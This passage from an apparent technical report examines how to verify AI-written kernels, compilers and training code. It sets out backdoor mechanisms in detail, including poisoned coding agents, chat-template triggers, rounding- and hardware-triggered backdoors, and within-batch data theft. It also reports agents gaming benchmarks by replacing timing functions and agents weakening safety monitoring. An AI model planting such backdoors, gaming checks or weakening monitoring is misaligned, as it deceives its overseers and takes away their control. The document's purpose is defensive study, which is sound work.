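The correction becomes less reliable for long answers. Suppose the two programs' log probabilities differ by 0.001 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, differences that all have the same sign add up to 1, so the two probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of e, about 2.7. Differences with random signs would add up to only about 0.03. Engineers should therefore check the average signed difference as well as the average absolute difference.

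An engineer can test a change to either program by comparing token probabilities, as for a change to serving code. Both programs load the same weights, and the training code computes the probability of each token in answers that the serving code generated. The training code must receive those answers as token IDs rather than text, because tokenizing the text again can produce a different sequence.

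A mismatch can also come from an ordinary bug. After each update, the system copies the new weights to the serving machines, often converting them to another format. If it skips a layer, the serving machines keep using the old weights for that layer. The correction factor may then hide the fault by letting training continue. It makes sense to record the mismatch at every step, even when the correction is on, and to investigate any sudden rise. Comparing the training and serving weights after each copy, much as Plumbline checks an export, would catch a skipped layer directly.

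Engineers can completely remove the numerical mismatch between the training and serving programs by using the same batch-invariant kernels with the same settings in both. These kernels make serving slower, which matters in reinforcement learning because generating answers often takes up most of the run.

### Changes meant to alter training

Some changes have no reference, because engineers want a different result. If an agent adds a new optimizer, the weights should differ from the old ones after the first step. No existing program defines what the trained model should be, but engineers can still specify much of the change exactly:

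- **The old path.** With the new optimizer switched off, the pipeline should give the same bits as before.
- **The formula.** A short float64 program can recalculate one update from the same gradients. Some cases can even be worked out by hand. In the first step of Adam, a standard optimizer, almost every weight moves by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 3 becomes about 0.499.
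- **Parallelism.** The new optimizer on many GPUs should compute the same update as on one, apart from rounding.
- **Resuming.** The optimizer's complete state should survive a save and a restart.
- **Everything else.** The data, the first loss and the first gradients should not change, because the optimizer has not acted yet.

These checks show that the code implements the intended method. They can't show that the method trains a better model, which takes comparison runs.

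Training results vary, so a single pair of runs is rarely enough. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which identical training runs differed by up to 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, even with fixed random seeds. Suppose the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point and the new optimizer adds half a point. With the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level as in the serving example, an engineer needs about

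2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 63

runs of each version. That may be affordable for a small model but not for a large one. Engineers therefore test on small models and assume that the gain will carry over, which it may not.

For a fair comparison, engineers should give the old and new versions of the pipeline the same amount of tuning, because a new optimizer, for example, may need a different learning rate. If the change alters the loss function, the two training losses measure different things, so engineers have to score both models on a test that the change does not affect.

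AI agents can also try many changes quickly, which makes it more likely that a useless one will look like an improvement by chance. If an agent tests 20 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Engineers can guard against this by choosing the measure and the number of runs in advance, and repeating the winning comparison with new random seeds.

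A disappointing result is also hard to interpret. If the new optimizer does slightly worse than the old one, the idea may be poor or the code may have a bug, and the final score looks the same either way. Checking the update formula and the parallelism before running the comparison makes it less likely that a bug explains the result.

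## Hidden functionality that checks can miss

Tests catch many honest mistakes because nobody designed those mistakes to evade them. Hidden functionality is harder to catch because whoever adds it can choose the rare input or condition that activates it, called the trigger. Security researchers call hidden functionality with such a trigger a backdoor.

### How a backdoor could get into AI-written code

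An attacker can poison a coding agent so that it writes normal code until it meets a trigger. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, which is called remote code execution. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a "sleeper agent", and that frontier agents can spot such edits in the weights. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique outside research.

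Very little poisoned data may be enough to plant a backdoor in a code model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a study in which about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000 produced a working one. The trigger can be the codebase that a file belongs to rather than a fixed phrase, so an agent could do well on every coding benchmark and misbehave only when it edits one particular serving framework.

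Researchers have tested such attacks in realistic conditions. *Kerkoporta* (2026) plants backdoors in two small Qwen models and runs them inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that let a model edit and run code. It distinguishes whether a model responds to the trigger from whether the whole attack succeeds, because a model can respond and still produce a command that doesn't work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors planted earlier, in the general text a model learns from before agent training.

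Retraining a suspect agent is a weak defence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that poisoned models behave normally under almost all conditions, and that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors in Anthropic's experiments.

Attackers can also plant instructions in what the agent reads, without tampering with the agent itself. Microsoft describes a feature request that contained step-by-step instructions for a coding bot. The bot followed them and added an invisible malicious tag to a documentation file. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) warns that agents may copy malicious logic from code examples in documentation into the files they write, including server configuration files. The paper studies what happens after an agent loads the documentation, but does not establish how often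 an agent would choose to load it.

Serving software can also contain planted instructions. A chat template formats a conversation into the text a model reads. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a tampered template made a coding assistant add an attacker's script to the apps it built, but only after the developer made a particular, ordinary-sounding request. In five trials without that request, every generated file was clean. The backdoor was in the template rather than the model's weights, so a reviewer who treated the template as harmless configuration would have missed it.

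A coding agent could also hide functionality for its own aims, with no attacker involved, though these experiments don't demonstrate this. The kernels that replaced a benchmark's timing functions are a milder, related case, since they tampered with other code but only to raise a score. Banerjee warns that an attacker could poison a leading company's own training data and compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it.

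A reviewer doesn't need to know which of these things happened. In each case, the agent's unwanted code is in the change, and the reviewer has to find it before its trigger occurs.

### Why random tests rarely find a trigger

If a random test activates a fault with probability p, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The softmax kernel that returns zeros when its first input is exactly 1234.5 fails on one of the 2^32 float32 bit patterns for that input. If tests draw the input evenly from all of those patterns, a million tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the fault. A 95% chance would take about 13 billion tests.

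Many KernelBench tasks draw only numbers between 0 and 1, which would make p zero.

Attackers can make triggers much rarer than a single number. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) used a text trigger with 22 bits of entropy, or about 4.8 million equally likely patterns, and an image trigger with 300 bits.

| What activates the fault | Chance that a million random tests find it |
|---|---|
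| 1% of inputs | Practically certain |
| ImpNet's text pattern | About 1 in 5 |
| One float32 value | About 1 in 4,300 |
| Two float32 values together | About 1 in 18 trillion |
| ImpNet's image pattern | About 1 in 2 × 10^84 |

The figure for the text pattern is for a tester who already knows what style of pattern to look for. Testing with ordinary text would work less well, since Clifford and colleagues found no match in all of Wikipedia.

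Testers can improve their chances of finding hidden functionality by recording which instructions ran. If the exception for 1234.5 is a separate branch, a coverage tool will show that a million tests never entered it, and a reviewer can read that branch. This would also have helped with the three faults that RESOLVE missed because the faulty code never ran. But legitimate error handling often doesn't run during tests either, so a reviewer may have a lot to read. Compilers also turn small conditions into arithmetic that runs on every input, and then coverage shows nothing unusual. Coverage tools are standard in ordinary software, but how well they detect deliberate triggers in AI-written kernels is largely unmeasured.

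A proof over all inputs rules out a hidden exception no matter how rare its trigger is, but only for the shapes, outputs and memory that the theorem covers. Most kernel proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they can miss backdoors that depend on rounding.

### Backdoors that rounding activates

A compiler for AI models might simplify ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1 to 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the last bits of their results differ. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit such differences without modifying the compiler.

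The DcL-BD attack prepares a model whose trigger has no effect before compilation. An ordinary compiler then slightly changes the model's rounding. On inputs with the trigger, the compiled model magnifies that change until it alters the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the answer the attacker wanted no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean models. After compilation, the trigger produced that answer on 96.6% to 100% of inputs. On inputs without the trigger, the original and compiled models gave the same prediction at least 99.9% of the time.

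This compilation would pass a check that proves equivalence over the real numbers, because the compiler applied valid algebra. It would probably also pass a tolerance test on ordinary inputs. When Chen and colleagues compiled ordinary models, the outputs changed by less than one part in a million.

A bitwise test would flag the compiled model without having to find the trigger. In all 18 combinations of ordinary model, compiler and hardware that the team examined, 100 test inputs were enough to show a difference in the bits. But the test also rejects harmless compiled models, so an engineer who wants the compiler's speed has to repeat the safety tests on the compiled model, and those tests can still miss a rare trigger.

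The repeated check has to use the exact configuration that will serve users. Chen and colleagues built one model whose backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU but stayed at chance level in five other setups. Further training does not reliably remove such backdoors. On three models, it cut the success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, still above the rate for clean models.

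The team also looked for triggers in 100 popular public models that nobody had tampered with. In 31 of them, they found a pattern that made the compiled model disagree with the original at least 80% of the time. This shows that compilation can predictably change a model's answer. It doesn't show that an attacker could easily exploit this, because the researchers searched for inputs on which a model's top two answers were nearly tied, where a tiny change can reverse the order, and the patterns they found were large.

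### The same weights on different chips

Moving a model to another chip also changes its rounding. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a demonstration with a model connected to Codex, which had permission to run commands. When the model ran on a Mac, a user's greeting opened the Calculator app. When it ran on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, the same greeting got only a polite reply. The weight files were identical, and the model contained no check for the device's name.

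The chips treat some extremely small numbers differently. CertiK doubled 4,096 bfloat16 values of size 2^−130 on both machines. The A100 gave the correct answer every time, while the Mac always returned zero. This error is far below any tolerance a kernel test would use.

In *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), the platform a model runs on triggers the attack, so it works on ordinary prompts. Given the same prompts, one of the paper's modified models was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform as elsewhere, while its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. Someone who tested the model on a different platform would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

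The best evidence for bitwise tests comes from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* by Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), who tried to make three image models classify a chosen picture differently on different NVIDIA GPUs. Across five GPU setups, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair but one. The exception was a pair of A100 configurations that gave bit-identical results for one of the models. Using float32 instead of a 16-bit format did not stop the attack.

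These attacks complicate the review of an AI-written kernel, because a kernel with no hidden functionality can activate a backdoor in the weights just by adding numbers in a different order. If the new kernel's outputs match the old one's bit for bit on the deployment hardware, this can't happen on the inputs tested. Otherwise, engineers should repeat the model's safety tests with the new kernel on each type of chip that will run it. These tests should catch an attack like FloatDoor, which needs no special input, but they are much less likely to catch one that also needs a rare prompt.

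### A compromised compiler

Unlike DcL-BD, which uses a compiler that has not been tampered with, ImpNet relies on a malicious one. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used AI compiler, to add a backdoor to every model it compiled. The backdoor worked on every input that contained the trigger and did not affect the model's outputs on other inputs.

ImpNet is a backdoor inserted during compilation, so inspecting the training data, the weights or the model's code can't reveal it. It is also hard to find afterwards. In one compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function in a program of tens of thousands of lines. Static tools that look for memory errors would find nothing wrong, since the added code has none. A digital signature would prove who supplied the compiled model, but not that the supplier's compiler was uncompromised.

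Running each input twice, once with a little random noise, could expose a trigger that the noise destroys. It would also double the compute needed for serving, and Clifford and colleagues expect that attackers could design triggers that survive the noise. They conclude that only provenance, a verifiable link from the original model to the final binary, would reliably solve the problem.

Translation validation could provide such a link, and it would reject ImpNet because the source model doesn't contain the backdoor. But validators can't yet check a whole compiled model. Until they can, engineers can build the compiler from source they have reviewed, although a compromised compiler can insert its malicious code into the new compiler it builds.

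### Requests that share a batch

An agent that edits a model's code can also hide functionality in the model's structure, the graph of operations that its inputs pass through. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys such attacks. In one experiment, researchers reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. An architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for one stored in the weights. In a related study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added structure. Scanners have flagged similar structures in public models, but nobody has publicly shown that those can be triggered.

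Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to batching in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. Their backdoors let one user read or replace the answer to another user's request in the same batch. Testing each request by itself would not reveal the attack, because it needs two requests.

To rule such leaks out, they built a checker that tracks whose data can influence each number in the model.

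1. The checker labels each user's inputs with that user's number. Weights get a neutral label.
2. It follows the labels through every operation. If an operation combines numbers from users 1 and 3, its result carries both labels.
3. It looks at the outputs. If every part of user 1's answer carries only label 1, no other request can have affected it.

The checker stores only the lowest and highest label for each number so that it runs faster. That is enough, because if the two labels are equal, only one user's data is involved.

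Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 public model files in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models. It proved that 361 kept requests separate and found leaks in 269. It reached neither conclusion for the rest, partly because it needs fixed tensor sizes and a rule for every operation. No model took more than 30 minutes to check.

The 269 leaks were accidental and came from an operation that converts numbers to 8 bits, setting the spacing between values from the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch. Suppose one user's numbers run from −1 to 1. The spacing is 2/255, or about 0.008, and 0.3 becomes 0.298. If another user's request in the batch contains 100, the spacing grows to about 0.4 and the same 0.3 becomes 0.396. The first user's results then depend on the other user's data. Küchler and colleagues think this leak would be difficult to exploit.

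A bitwise test for batch invariance could catch this accident, because any other request with large numbers changes the result. The test would probably miss a deliberate leak that occurs only after a trigger, but the checker would find it. The checker's proof holds only for the input sizes it examined, so engineers have to run the checker on every version they deploy. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the serving code outside the model are correct.

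### Effects outside the specification

Clifford and colleagues mention an earlier attack on AI software that created a file on the machine running the model. Comparing returned values would miss the file, so such effects need separate checks.

| Unwanted effect | Check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the kernel's arrays | Proof of memory bounds, or NVIDIA's memcheck | ProofWright has proved this for most of the kernels it was tried on; memcheck sees only accesses that occur during a run |
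| Calling code that a kernel doesn't need | A restricted language such as Kuiper | Tried on KernelBench's single operations; the code that launches the kernels is unverified |
| Opening files or network connections | Permissions that block both | Routine for ordinary software; little measured for AI-written infrastructure |
| Revealing data through running time | A ban on branches and addresses that depend on the data | Established in cryptography; Volta has a similar rule for other reasons |

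Permissions work even if no one finds the trigger. If Codex had not been allowed to run commands, the request from CertiK's model to open the Calculator would have failed. A kernel ordinarily can't open a network connection, but the CPU code that launches it can. A cautious team could therefore let agents write kernels in a restricted language and keep the launch code under human control.

Some hidden code can leak data using only the access that the program needs to do its job. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes hidden logic in a model's code that searches the fine-tuning data for secrets, such as passwords, and makes the model reproduce them later when given a trigger. Blocking the network during training wouldn't prevent this, because the secrets are stored in the finished model. Comparing the gradients with those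 from an independent implementation, as Plumbline does, might expose the extra logic, but only if the test data included something that the code would detect as a secret.

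## Trusting the specification, the tools and the reviewers

A machine-checked proof shows only that code meets its specification, so a proof can succeed and still guarantee nothing. Suppose an agent proves this theorem about a softmax kernel that takes n scores:

if n > 0, n is a multiple of 256 and n < 256, then the kernel returns softmax(x)

No number meets all three conditions. In logic, an "if" statement with an impossible premise counts as true, so a proof assistant would accept this theorem for any kernel, including one that returns only zeros. Such a theorem is called vacuous, and one wrong symbol, such as < in place of ≥, can produce one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that in 2001 Beer and colleagues published a method for detecting vacuous specifications.

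*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case in which a formal theorem about the Fresnel integrals (two functions used in optics) had premises that contradicted each other. The theorem's statement had passed a check for faithfulness, in which it was translated back into ordinary language, and only a later review of the proof revealed the contradiction. The project now has a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the premises most likely contradict each other.

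A theorem can also have a sensible premise but a conclusion that is too weak, as when it proves only safety. Requiring a softmax kernel's outputs to be positive and sum to 1 is a weak specification, because a kernel that returns 1/n regardless of the scores would satisfy it.

Such gaps are easy to overlook. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a program that should find every number two lists share. Its specification requires each returned number to be in both lists, but doesn't require the program to return all such numbers. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the program should return [2, 3], but an empty list also satisfies the specification. The program still verifies after someone deletes the lines that add numbers to the result.

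AI models often write specifications with gaps. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for between 51% and 58%. Newer models may do better. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Most bad specifications don't look empty. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed failed specifications and counted 60 that were too weak and only 4 that were trivial, such as those with a postcondition that is always true.

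### Checking a specification

The simplest safeguard is to finalize the specification before anyone writes the candidate, and to prevent the candidate's author from changing it. RESOLVE and LARK both do a version of this.

An engineer can show that a theorem isn't vacuous by proving that at least one input meets its premise. Zhang and colleagues did this with a single proof that covers every list of kernel arguments LARK accepts. But the premise may still be too narrow. If only n = 512 meets it, the theorem guarantees nothing about any other size. Engineers should also check that the premise covers the sizes the system will use, and read the list of the proof's other assumptions.

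Mutants can test a specification too. An engineer changes the code, leaves the specification alone and runs the verifier again. If the mutant still passes, either it behaves exactly like the original or the specification has a gap. Amaral and colleagues tried this on 794 programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. They manually examined 284 of the mutants that passed and found five weak specifications.

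Verifiers usually reject nearly all mutants. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), they rejected 25,163 of 25,457, or about 99%. This rate can overstate how strong a specification is, since a verifier may reject a mutant only because the old proof no longer fits the changed code. *SpecRL* (2026) tests the specification more directly by giving it wrong outputs that it should reject. For the scores 0 and ln 3, for example, softmax returns 0.25 and 0.75. A specification that also accepts 0.5 and 0.5 is too weak.

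AI auditors can help find gaps in specifications. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) planted gaps in the specifications of 12 small programs, and all 12 programs still passed verification. An AI auditor found 10 of the gaps and raised no false alarms on the 12 intact versions. The sample is small and the gaps were artificial, so the result is weak evidence about specifications for production code.

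### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Even with a good specification, engineers have to trust the tools that turn source code into a running program. Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can carry a backdoor that does not appear in its source code.

1. An attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source. When the compiler processes the login program, it inserts code that accepts the attacker's password. When it processes its own source, it inserts both rules.
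2. The attacker compiles this source, which produces a compromised compiler.
3. The attacker deletes the two rules from the source.
4. Anyone who uses the compromised compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets another compromised compiler.

Reading the source can't reveal the attack. The target could just as well be an attention kernel as a login program.

David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005 and extended in his 2009 dissertation. It needs the suspect compiler A, A's source code, and a second compiler T.

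1. Compile the source with A. The result should match A bit for bit, which confirms that the build is repeatable. A compromised compiler can pass this step.
2. Compile the same source with T, and call the result B. B contains different machine instructions from A because T generates code differently, but it should behave as the source describes.
3. Compile the source again, this time with B, and call the result C.
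4. Compare C with A. If A is honest, they match bit for bit, because A and B behave the same way and so produce the same output from the same source. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, C lacks it and the comparison fails.

The method assumes that T does not insert the same attack when it compiles A's source. T can be slow and even contain an unrelated backdoor. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, and it also exposed a deliberate backdoor in a Lisp compiler. A mismatch can come from something as simple as a timestamp in the file, so it doesn't prove an attack.

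The method suits compilers that can compile themselves, such as GCC and Clang. XLA and TVM don't compile themselves, so engineers would first check the C++ compiler and then build both with it. Outsiders can't check ptxas this way because NVIDIA distributes it only as a binary.

### Reproducible builds and provenance

A build is reproducible if everyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same binary. Several organizations can then build a program independently and compare the results, and an attacker who compromises one build server will cause a mismatch. If the organizations all use a compiler that inserts a backdoor, however, their binaries will match and all contain it. Builds that use AI compilers may not be reproducible, because many of these compilers time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, which may vary between runs. Engineers can avoid this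 by recording the choice and reusing it.

Signed provenance is a statement from the build server that identifies the source version, the tools and the resulting binary. The signature lets a user check that nobody has since altered the statement or swapped the binary. The statement is only as trustworthy as the build server and its signing key.

Both methods help establish which source made a binary, but they don't show that the source is good. A softmax kernel whose source has an exception for 1234.5 would build reproducibly and get a valid signature. The backdoor that reached the compression library xz in 2024 came from one of the project's maintainers, who was entitled to sign its releases.

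### When one AI writes the code, the compiler patch and the test

Wheeler's diverse double-compiling works because the two compilers are unlikely to share an attack. Tests work for a similar reason, since the person who writes the test may not repeat the programmer's mistake. If one AI writes everything, that independence is much weaker. An agent that misunderstands where RMSNorm's ε belongs may put it in the wrong place in both the kernel and the test's reference, and the test will then pass. A poisoned agent could also write a test that avoids its own trigger, or patch both compilers used in diverse double-compiling.

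Using a different AI as the reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with one bug planted in each of five functions. One function used the wrong method to interpolate between rates. In all five runs, Claude, reviewing code from its own model family, flagged an assumption that the data was sorted but marked the function correct. Adding reviewers from other model families still left detection ranging from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required.

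A proof assistant avoids part of this problem, unless the same agent can edit the specification or the proof assistant itself. It makes sense to give those parts a different author and a human reviewer, even when an agent writes everything else.

### How much code people can review

Human reviewers now have more code to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. When the company reached its target in April 2026, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its early-2025 level.

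| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that counting reverts misses many defects.

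Reverts are an especially weak measure of silent faults. An engineer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. If a training pipeline gives some tokens too much weight, the model may turn out only slightly worse, and nobody may look for the cause. Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, as Anthropic did with its routing bug. When the number of pull requests grows quickly, reverts of older changes also make up a smaller share of all pull requests.

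Other projects show a similar decline in human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset got no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line.

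Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick important changes and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can, work that depends on the change stops until someone understands it. Auditing a sample would take far less time than reviewing every line, though it could easily miss a single malicious change. A flawed change could also pass the audit, because the audit tests whether people understand the code, and they can understand a kernel's design well without noticing one bad constant.

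### How often reviewers find a flaw

Human reviewers often miss flaws even when they read the code. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which reviewers did much better on a textbook vulnerability than on a less recognizable one. In a study of 150 developers, *Less is More* (2022) found that telling reviewers to look for security problems had a significant effect on whether they found them. Without such a prompt, few people may check at all. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that only 2 of 14 developers caught security problems in AI-written code without being told about them.

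AI reviewers have beaten some human ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), they found many more planted bugs than paid contractors did, although the contractors sometimes lacked the necessary expertise. Three studies from 2026 give a more detailed picture:

- Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into large C, C++ and Rust projects.
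- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on 31 vulnerable changes.
- Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 55 faulty patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, along with 35 correct ones.

| Study | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* | People | 81% found the textbook flaw; 40% found the other |
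| Yang and colleagues | Eight AI models | Found 32.5% to 78.1% of the flaws |
| Chen and colleagues | CodeRabbit | Blocked 24 of 31 changes, but identified the flaw in only 16 |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort | Rejected 22% of the faulty patches |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | Rejected 55% of the faulty patches |

*CyberDual* (2026) reports higher rates for planted vulnerabilities, with AI reviewers catching 85% to 91%. The studies used different tasks, so these rates don't show whether people or AI models are better reviewers. None of the studies focused on kernels or training pipelines.

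A reviewer can also block a bad change for the wrong reason. In one case from Chen and colleagues, CodeRabbit blocked a change that let users of one project open another project's saved sessions, but its review described an unrelated problem. A developer who fixed only what the review mentioned would have left the vulnerability in place. Missing checks were particularly hard to identify. CodeRabbit blocked 9 of the 14 changes that lacked a necessary check but identified the missing check in only 3.

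The results from Shen and colleagues also depend on the specification. For 32 of the 55 faulty patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. A reviewer who accepted one of those patches may have read the request correctly. The models did not approve everything, since they rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%).

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it would if they missed flaws independently, because some flaws are harder for every model. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all eight would have missed the same flaw only about once in 5,400 cases. An attacker who can run the same reviewers privately can also keep revising a change until they all accept it.

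### Changes to tests and monitoring

Changes to tests, tolerances, reference outputs and alerts need separate approval, because they alter the check itself. If an agent changes a sampler and its test in one pull request, a pass doesn't show whether the agent improved the sampler or weakened the test. A reviewer can separate the two by running each version of the test on other code:

1. **The new sampler with the old test.** Every failure should follow from a change that somebody asked for.
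2. **The old sampler with the new test.** The test should fail where the behaviour was meant to change. If it passes, it doesn't check the change.
3. **Both tests on the same mutants.** If the old test caught 90 of 100 and the new one catches 70, the agent has probably weakened the test.

A practical rule lets agents add tests freely, since they can write many useful ones, but requires a person's approval before they change or delete one. The same rule should cover the settings that decide which tests run, because an agent can disable a test without editing it. The rule works best if the agent's account has no permission to merge such changes.

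Monitoring is easier to weaken unnoticed because deleting an alert doesn't make any test fail. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission. Engineers can guard against this by regularly triggering each alert on purpose. For example, they can make a test server return a known wrong token and check that the warning reaches a person through a system the agents can't edit.
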